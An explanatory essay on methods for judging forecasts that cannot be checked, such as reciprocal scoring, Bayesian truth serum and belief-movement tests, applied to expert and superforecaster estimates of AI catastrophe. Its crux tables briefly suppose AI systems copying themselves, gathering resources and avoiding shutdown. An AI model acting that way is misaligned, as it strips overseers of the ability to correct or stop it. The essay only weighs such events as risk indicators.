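In June 2021 Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month. The questions covered COVID cases and vaccinations, share and oil prices, temperatures and earthquakes. The researchers recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes depended on luck.

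The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error over the full range of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People under reciprocal scoring made best guesses as accurate as those of people under Brier scoring, but did slightly worse when the researchers also counted the high and low ends of their forecasts. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted about as many sources. So a prize for predicting skilled forecasters' answers can make people try as hard as a prize for predicting actual events.

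However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes that depended on the real outcomes, and the questions covered subjects on which superforecasters have a good record. Anyone trying to predict the panel's forecasts was therefore predicting what people with a reason to be accurate would say. A panel forecasting extinction can't have the same incentive, because nobody can pay it for being right.

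A second study, in August 2020, came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID under various policies, such as a national mask mandate, and earned bonuses for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates for 2020. Most of those estimates can't be checked because the US didn't adopt the policies, but the forecasters also estimated deaths with no sudden change of policy. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there were nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed closely about which policies would work, but the forecasters were, on the whole, far too optimistic about the epidemic.

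Karger and colleagues also asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. These answers are reassuring for a forecast of deaths, but the forecasters had no long-standing quarrel with the other team.

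### Bayesian truth serum

The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed another way to reward honesty in 2004. Under his method, known as Bayesian truth serum, each member of a group answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A member who gives answer k receives an information score of

ln(xₖ / yₖ)

where xₖ is the share who actually gave that answer and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that members predicted. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than the group expected. Members also receive a prediction score,

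Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

summed over all the answers, where pⱼ is the share that the member predicted for answer j. This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of a group privately think the chance of extinction from AI is below 1%, and every member expects only 15% to think so. Those 30% get an information score of ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2, or 0.69. The other 70% gave an answer that the group expected from 85%, so they get ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Everyone gets a prediction score of −0.07 for guessing 15% instead of 30%.

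The method relies on the fact that people who hold a view have a reason to think it more common than others do, because they know of at least one person who holds it. Say everyone starts out thinking that a view is held by either 10% or 30% of a large group, with equal probability. Someone who holds it should now consider 30% three times as likely as 10%, and so expects a share of 25%. Someone who doesn't hold it expects about 19%. The group's average prediction is therefore lower than the holder's, and the holder expects the view to turn out surprisingly common. Working through both cases gives these expected information scores:

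| | Answers honestly | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the view | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Does not hold the view | 0.01 | −0.20 |

Both methods reward honesty if the other participants are honest and everyone reasons from the same starting point. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the wider evidence on such methods as limited and mixed.

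The gap between x and y is useful even if nobody gets paid. If 30% of the staff at an AI safety organisation privately put the risk below 1%, but the staff expected only 15% to do so, dissent is twice as common as they believe. The same survey could find that 30% of a sceptical computer science department privately put the risk above 10%. In either place, dissenters may be keeping quiet because they think they are nearly alone.

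A gap can also have more ordinary causes. Colleagues may not know what the others think because they have never discussed the subject. A more direct way to test whether people are hiding their views would be to ask a randomly chosen half of the staff to sign their answers, then compare the two halves. A small sample can also produce a gap by chance. In a random sample of 40 people from a large organisation, an observed share of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 16%, hardly more than the staff expected. Even a real hidden minority may be wrong, since the survey would measure how many people hold a view and not how much they know about AI.

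### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a prediction market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. If the previous forecast was q₀, a trader who changes it to q receives

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

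where r is the final forecast. A trader who raises the estimate from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 if the market closes at 12% and loses 0.017 if it closes at 5%. The last few traders get a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for a fair comparison. An organiser who wants about 30 scored traders and ten on the flat fee would close the market with a probability of 1 in 40 after each forecast.

The delay matters because paying people only for agreement gives them a reason to push others towards certainty. If a forecast of q earns r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q) when the comparison forecast is r, two people who both say 50% get −0.69 each, and two who both say 1% get −0.06. On a question about extinction, people would therefore have an incentive to talk the risk down whatever they believe. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the incentive to mislead disappears if enough people with independent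 evidence trade between a forecast and the one it is compared with, because their evidence outweighs any one trader's influence. Under their scheme, traders earn nothing if they all repeat the previous forecast.

The proof assumes that all traders are rational and would agree if they had the same evidence, which isn't true of worried and sceptical forecasters. It also assumes that the traders' evidence is independent given the truth, so it doesn't cover people who have read the same few books and blog posts.

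*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is even more sceptical and compares such a market to a bubble in an asset with no fundamental value. A 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate is only weak evidence that such markets work. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of the findings, but the traders had thought they were betting on the actual replication results. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments on their design to future work.

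### The best predictors of others saw less risk

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted other people's. For dates after 2030, only the predictions of other people's forecasts earned rewards. Participants therefore had no reason to move their own forecasts towards the group's, but they also had no direct reward for accuracy.

The people with the highest intersubjective accuracy were much less worried than those with the lowest. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the top fifth said 1.1% and the bottom fifth 32%. Hadshar gives the medians for AI:

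| Outcome by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Top fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-caused catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave far lower forecasts than participants overall, and the experts and superforecasters among them disagreed less. For extinction from AI, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' among all participants, but less than three times among the top fifth of each group. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

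Whether it is better to speed up science can depend on whose forecasts one trusts. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) calculates that experts' forecasts about engineered viruses imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, it can be better not to speed science up. Reaching the same conclusion from the superforecasters' figures requires valuing humanity's distant future extremely highly. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

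The flattering explanation for the pattern is that people who predict others well are better forecasters in general, and better forecasters see less risk. The first claim has some support. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who predict others well also tend to forecast short-range questions well. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* recommends intersubjective measures as a quick way to find good forecasters, because it takes about 100 resolved questions to tell skill from luck.

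But the pattern could also appear if nobody had any skill. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone's guess about the group's median is a mixture of their own forecast and the true median, with a weight w on their own. Then

error = w × (own forecast − true median)

If the true median is 1% and w is one half, someone who believes 0.1% misses by 0.45 percentage points, while someone who believes 32% misses by 15.5 points. Nobody can guess more than one point below a median of 1%, so all the large misses come from worried people. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk in the same tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, as this explanation predicts.

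The explanation also predicts what the best scorers should believe. Participants guessed two medians for extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. If both counted equally and w was the same for everyone, somebody who believed 3.5% would have the lowest total squared error. The top fifth of superforecasters were at 0.4% and the top fifth of experts at 1.1%, both well below that. But Hadshar reports that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. If most of the differences between individuals' scores also came from guesses about the superforecasters, the best scorers should believe about 1%. The experts' 1.1% fits this almost exactly, and the superforecasters' 0.4% is fairly close.

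Friendship may also have helped. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Experts who knew the group well would have predicted its forecasts better, and might also have picked up its views.

Carelessness could explain the worst scores. A participant in a hurry might enter 5% or 10% for one danger after another, without thinking about the difference between 5% and 0.05%, and predict other people's answers just as carelessly. This fits two results in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary: people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for other risks, and better predictors of others gave lower estimates for every source of risk. But a few careless people hardly move a median, so carelessness doesn't explain why the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at a quarter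 of their whole group's figure. The researchers could test the explanation by removing everyone who spent little time on the questions, or who gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, and checking whether better predictors still gave lower estimates.

The same tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and long-term risk estimates, which is another, weak check on the flattering explanation. Suppose that predicting others well has a correlation of 0.4 with short-run accuracy and −0.4 with risk estimates, and that nothing else connects the two. Accuracy and risk estimates should then have a correlation of about −0.16, which is close to the smallest that a tournament of this size could detect. The absence of a link therefore doesn't refute the explanation, though a link would have been the best evidence for it.

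Most of the pattern could come from the influence of people's own views and from who knew whom. I would therefore lower a forecast of AI catastrophe only slightly because of it, not by the factor of four or twelve that separates the top fifths from their groups.

### A shared mistake costs nothing

All these scores have trouble with an error that everyone makes. Take the Millennium Prize question, on which top forecasters gave 5% to something that happened within months. Imagine that one of them had said 60%:

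| Forecast | Squared distance from the panel's 5% | Brier score after the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Reciprocal scoring would have ranked this forecaster last, and only the outcome could have corrected the ranking. With extinction, the correction never comes.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum would not have helped the lone forecaster either. It rewards a minority view for being more common than the group expected. If one person in a hundred holds a view and the group expected three, the information score is ln(1/3), or −1.1, even if that person is right.

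The organiser's choice of panel also determines which forecasts score well. Someone who puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% matches the tournament's AI experts, but that figure is about eight times as high as its superforecasters' forecast. A panel drawn from the AI safety community would penalise low forecasts, while a panel of people who dismiss the subject as science fiction would penalise high ones. Anyone who reports a good intersubjective score should say whose forecasts it was measured against.

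Karger and colleagues describe a variant that makes better use of such camps. Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. For AI, sceptics could predict the median forecasts of worried researchers, including those for each step towards catastrophe, and worried researchers could do the same for the sceptics. Somebody who fails badly has probably not understood the view they reject, which is a reason to give less weight to their arguments against it.

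### A predicted vote mistaken for a probability

Predictions about other people are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. No objective test could show which scenario came closest to reality, so panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in December 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one.

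The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of a vote isn't a probability, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't the same as giving them a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and announcement in November 2025.

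A panelist who expects 23% of the votes to go to the rapid scenario could give it anywhere from a 0% to a 69% chance of coming first. A scenario needs at least a third of the votes to come first among three, so a panelist who is certain that exactly 23% will choose the rapid scenario gives it no chance. If a panelist is unsure of the share and gives the scenario a probability P of coming first, its expected share is at least P/3, so an expected share of 23% allows P to be as high as 69%.

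The mistake would carry over into any forecast of catastrophe that used the 23% figure. The panel's median expert later gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 if progress is rapid. Multiplying that by 23% would put the rapid scenario's contribution to the overall risk at about 1.2 percentage points, but the vote shares are compatible with any contribution from zero to about 3.5 points.

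## Test whether opinions move as evidence should move them

Another check that doesn't require knowing the outcome is to compare a forecaster's current forecasts with their earlier ones. Suppose Gita gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 5% chance but is sure that next year's AI models will be alarming enough to raise that to 10%. Gita should say 10% now. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects their probability to rise on average should therefore raise it now.

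The rule is about the average change, which isn't always the most likely one. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2100 should expect that figure to fall slightly in most years, as time passes without a catastrophe, with a small chance of a jump towards 100%. A long run of small cuts is therefore no sign of irrationality. But large rises from a low starting point should be rare. If Gita's estimate is 5%, the chance that it ever reaches 20% can't be more than a quarter, because a quarter of 20% is already 5%.

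### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a statistical test. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the expected movement over the whole life of a forecast equals its initial uncertainty.

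The chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

The proof takes one line. If a forecast goes from p to p′, then

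movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p)

For a rational forecaster, p′ − p averages zero, so the whole expression does too. Below 50%, every rise adds to the excess and every fall reduces it, so the test mainly detects upward drift in low forecasts.

Suppose Gita's forecast goes from 5% to 20%, 10%, 30% and then 15%.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
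| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 20% | 0.0225 | −0.1125 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0700 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.0400 | −0.1200 |
| 30% to 15% | 0.0225 | 0.0825 |
| Total | 0.0950 | −0.0800 |

The movement of 0.095 is twice the total of 0.0475 expected from a forecast that starts at 5%, and Gita is now less certain than at the beginning. At 15%, a rational forecaster should expect another 0.1275 of movement before the question resolves.

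This is only weak evidence that Gita is irrational, because she may have happened to get four pieces of surprising news. Movement is never negative, so even a perfectly rational person's movement can be at least twice its expected value up to half the time. By the same reasoning, one could reject Gita's rationality at the usual 5% level only if her movement reached 20 times the expected amount, or 0.95. Augenblick and Rabin found tighter limits for some cases, such as a forecast that starts at 50%, for which they reduced the threshold from 5 to 2.69.

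With many forecast histories, luck averages out. The test subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each history, then divides the average difference by its standard error. A result above about 2 is evidence of too much movement, and a result below −2 is evidence of too little. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this version only when the total movement is at least 3. That takes about 63 complete histories that start at 5%, or nearly 800 that start at 0.38%, the typical superforecaster's forecast of extinction from AI. The histories should also concern different questions. If a hundred people all raised their p(doom) after trying ChatGPT, they reacted to the same news, so their histories provide little more evidence than one person's would.

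Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should once the researchers filtered out very rapid changes. Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or forgetting what one knew before. Too little movement can come from ignoring news or reading it as confirmation of a first impression.

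Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler add in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, forecasters probably overreact to each new model and each viral resignation letter, and would underreact to evidence that ought to settle the question.

Forecasts of extinction need a stricter standard, because much of the movement expected from a 5% forecast comes from cases where the disaster happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. Among survivors, forecasts that stayed below 50% should on average have moved less than p(1 − p), so if a panel of survivors shows the full p(1 − p), its forecasts have probably moved too much.

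The test also has a large blind spot. A person who says 20% every year, whatever happens, passes until the question resolves, because neither their forecast nor their uncertainty changes. To find out whether they are open to evidence, one has to ask what would change their mind.

### How much a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecast on a larger question. A good crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must make a difference. Suppose Hugo gives AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Hugo thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will catch an AI system copying itself to evade shutdown by 2030, and would then say 35%. The forecast after a "no" follows from the other numbers:

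(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) / 0.70 = 13.6%

If Hugo said that a "no" would leave the forecast at 20%, the two possible future forecasts would average 24.5%, so Hugo's forecast should already be 24.5% today. Many people make this mistake when they list what would worry them more but nothing that would worry them less.

The value of the crux is the movement that Hugo expects from it:

0.30 × (0.35 − 0.20)² + 0.70 × (0.136 − 0.20)² = 0.0096

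The Brier measure of a question's value is how much Hugo expects learning the answer to improve their Brier score. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe has a value of 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16, so the crux is worth about 6% of full knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a logarithmic measure, which replaces p(1 − p) with entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and again divides the expected fall by the value of full knowledge. Hugo's crux is worth 5.6% on this scale, so the choice of measure hardly matters for him, but it matters a great deal for sceptics. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives a crux a 1% chance of happening, and would move to 1% if it happened. The crux is worth 0.08% of full knowledge by the Brier measure and 1.8% by the logarithmic one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose logarithms in *Roots of Disagreement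 on AI Risk* because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. So it would be unfair to call them closed-minded just because they can't name a probable event that would make them much more worried.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

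In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues used these measures in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and jointly identify evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

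The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering only human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which humanity lives comfortably under permanent machine rule wouldn't count.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

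| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians, measured in percentage points, shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose slightly, though their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

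Even this small change owed little to the debate. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take an interest in AI risk after GPT-4 came out in March. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, a movement of 0.09, more than a third of the total movement expected of a 60% forecast before its question is resolved. The fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, the fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no explanation.

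Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One, which some readers of the XPT results had suspected, was that the two sides had never properly understood each other. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched fairly well. Sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about how hard it is to align AI and about goals, such as gathering resources, that would be useful to almost any AI. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and distrusted theory without examples.

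Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers judged the match themselves and may have missed an omission. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out that group's own first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A stricter test would have sceptics write the case for concern and see whether concerned judges could tell it from one written by the concerned group.

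### What would change their minds by 2030

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should agree once they assume the same near-term events. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent up to ten minutes on each of the best 33 and about an hour on each of four.

The table lists the most valuable questions that resolve by 2030, with one version of the question about dangerous abilities. All the figures are medians, and the medians in a row can come from different people, so the rows don't add up the way Hugo's numbers do.

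| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers officially declare war on each other, for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
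| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

Even each person's own best question provided only 5.3% of the value of full knowledge for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

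The median person on either side expected to learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answers to several questions that people often argue about, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models, and whether AI risk would become a partisan issue. Another question was whether AI would solve new mathematics problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave it 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Todd notes, and that would presumably count as a "yes". But the sceptics had said a "yes" would barely change their forecast of catastrophe, and the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried.

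Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant to measure how far a crux would bring two people together. The best crux for the typical pair was the one about copying, resources and shutdown, which METR or a similar evaluation group would have to confirm. The researchers illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
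| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two chances of a "yes" into 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the crux would close about one point of the 22.7. Their logarithmic measure puts the reduction at 5.35%. (They also give an expected gap of 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap.)

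A "yes" on the crux would drive Blake and Yael further apart. The gap between them narrows on average only because a "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. Yael doesn't expect it to narrow. At Yael's own 31.5% probability of a "yes", the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster expects no change in their own forecast on average. The narrowing comes from averaging in Blake's lower probability. When one person's forecast hardly moves, as Blake's does here, a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two disagree about how likely a "yes" is, no matter how much the answer would move the other person.

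For each group, the most valuable near-term question was whether its own peers would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median sceptic gave no weight to a change of mind among alignment researchers, and one sceptic explained that these people "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters, though much less than to its own side. The question about alignment researchers would widen the gap between the groups more than any other near-term question, because the likely answer is "no", which would make the concerned group more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

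Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. That is sensible, but peers' opinions make a poor crux in practice, because if everyone waits for their peers, the first person to change their mind must do so without the evidence the others find most persuasive. Someone who hears the news directly and then treats their colleagues' reactions to it as further evidence also counts the same news twice. Loyalty to a group could produce the same pattern, and this study can't distinguish loyalty from trust.

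There are also reasons to doubt all these conditional forecasts. Two versions of a question concerned AI killing people in two separate and increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any incidents, perhaps because people had started considering how governments would respond. The median concerned participant also said a US testing law would not change their forecast, yet three members of the group became less worried within weeks because politicians were paying attention.

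### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed far more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| At least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
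| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. (The figures are medians, so the rows for separate periods don't add up to these totals.) The median date at which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most intellectual work by 2100, but the sceptics expected a long delay between that and AI shaping the future. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

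This supports the third explanation, that the groups have different expectations for the long run. But the thousand-year question also counted milder disasters, and most of the convergence comes from that change, not from the longer period. At the end of the project, the concerned group's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. Its forecast of any severe outcome by 2100 was less than five times theirs, and over a thousand years it was 1.3 times. The concerned group still put the chance of an AI deliberately causing human extinction before 2100 at 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%.

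The fourth explanation was that the two sides disagree about how to reason on any subject. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of argument. Concerned participants started from the fact that large animals died out after humans arrived, and thought past technologies were a poor guide to something smarter than people. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside a more intelligent rival.

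The evidence for this explanation is the weakest of the four, because it comes from researchers reading what people wrote about AI. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only on AI, the difference between the groups doesn't reflect a general worldview and may be special pleading. Another reader thought the concerned group had to rely on theory because no superintelligence has ever existed. Asking both groups to forecast a few unprecedented events unrelated to AI would help settle this.

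### Finding better cruxes

The project may have missed the best questions. The institute has also tried to find cruxes through long interviews, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each branch gives the probability of the final outcome if the events along it happen. Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which events would most change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the XPT. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could eventually settle.

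Eight forecasters, all superforecasters or people with similar records, then rated the questions by making the same kind of "if" forecasts as Hugo. For comparison, they also rated the AI questions with the most participants on two forecasting websites.

| Question | Source | Average share of full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
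| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement or other basic rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligence | Websites | 0.28% |
| A well-known bet on whether AI will pass a Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due by 2030, interview questions scored nine times as high as website questions on average (p = 0.025). For questions due later, the ratio was 11, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

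The popular website questions may have done badly because of their subjects. Nearly half were about AI getting more capable, and only 7% were about harm, compared with 20% of the questions from interviews. This fits the finding that forecasting benchmark scores well is weak evidence of being right about catastrophe.

Still, the ninefold difference is between small numbers, and the highest-scoring question doesn't resolve until 2050. The 6.34% is also an average over eight people, so one or two high values could account for much of it, and it isn't comparable with the medians from the adversarial collaboration. All eight raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the ranking mostly reflects what would change sceptics' minds. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

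### Why four months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds in the XPT, even among the most active, although the tournament paid people for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. Another, who wanted calls, couldn't recall a comment thread where both sides learned something and changed their views. The adversarial collaboration had calls, moderators and smaller groups, but its participants barely converged either, so the format was probably not the main obstacle.

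Karger and colleagues find the XPT result puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. People can do that more freely in forecasts about 2100, because they won't soon be proved wrong. Karger and colleagues cite as support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the distant future. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely thinks the danger will begin after 2030 would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The same suspicion applies to sceptics, because their very low forecasts won't soon be proved wrong either.

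The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions must end up with the same probability once each one's probability and rationality are common knowledge, even if their private evidence differs. By this argument, honest disagreement of this kind should be impossible. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the usual reply, that people in real disputes seldom start from identical assumptions.

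If opinions don't move as evidence should move them, discussion may achieve very little. Evidence that two people interpret in the same way multiplies both their odds by the same number. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were 1 to 3 and the median sceptic's were 1 to 999, a ratio of 333. News that doubled both would leave the ratio unchanged. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence strong enough to multiply their odds by 333, and eight weeks of discussing mostly existing arguments could hardly supply that. By the end, the ratio had fallen to about 208.

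However, the participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean, so different starting odds can't be the full explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would change the risk. Ten participants thought it would mean more danger, eight less, and four no change. Some saw such growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, and others as proof that dangerous AI was close. Both camps included people with each view. People who interpret the same event in opposite ways can disagree more as evidence comes in, without either making a logical error. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates such differences into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Doing this for each pair of forecasters would show which disagreements evidence could settle.

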